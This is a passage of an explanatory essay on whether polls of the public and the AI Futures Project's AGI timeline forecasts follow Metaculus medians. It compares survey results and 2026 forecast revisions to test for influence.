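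Opinion polls are even harder to interpret, because they can be compared with two Metaculus medians. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, the median answer for AGI was 2025, close to that spring's median of January 2026 on the weak AGI question. In a British poll of 2,000 adults the same year, the median answer was the 2030s, which includes the median of October 2031 on the strong AGI question. The polls match Metaculus well only if each is compared with a different question, and few respondents are likely to have heard of Metaculus.

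The public does not simply follow forecasters in general, either. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that superforecasters' median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Timing can sometimes rule out a direct influence. In 2026, the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus crowd changed their dates at different times:

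| Period | Strong median on Metaculus | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Little net change: April 2033 in February, February 2033 by mid-year | Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Summer to autumn 2026 | Fell to November 2030 | Dates became only slightly earlier in August |
| November 2026 | No reading | AI that can replace the best AI researchers became likely in 2027 |

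The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the first change, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports the August one. If the AI Futures Project had been following Metaculus, it would have had little reason to move its dates in early 2026. Metaculus users can't have been reacting to the November revision either, because their median had already fallen. They could have responded to the group's spring update after a delay, and the drop in their median could have made the group more receptive to METR's report in November, but the dates themselves support neither idea.

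A change in the median that had nothing to do with AI would make a better test. The easing of the strong question's exam requirement or an influx of new users could cause such a change. If other people's dates moved soon afterwards, and no development in AI explained the move, Metaculus would be the likely cause.
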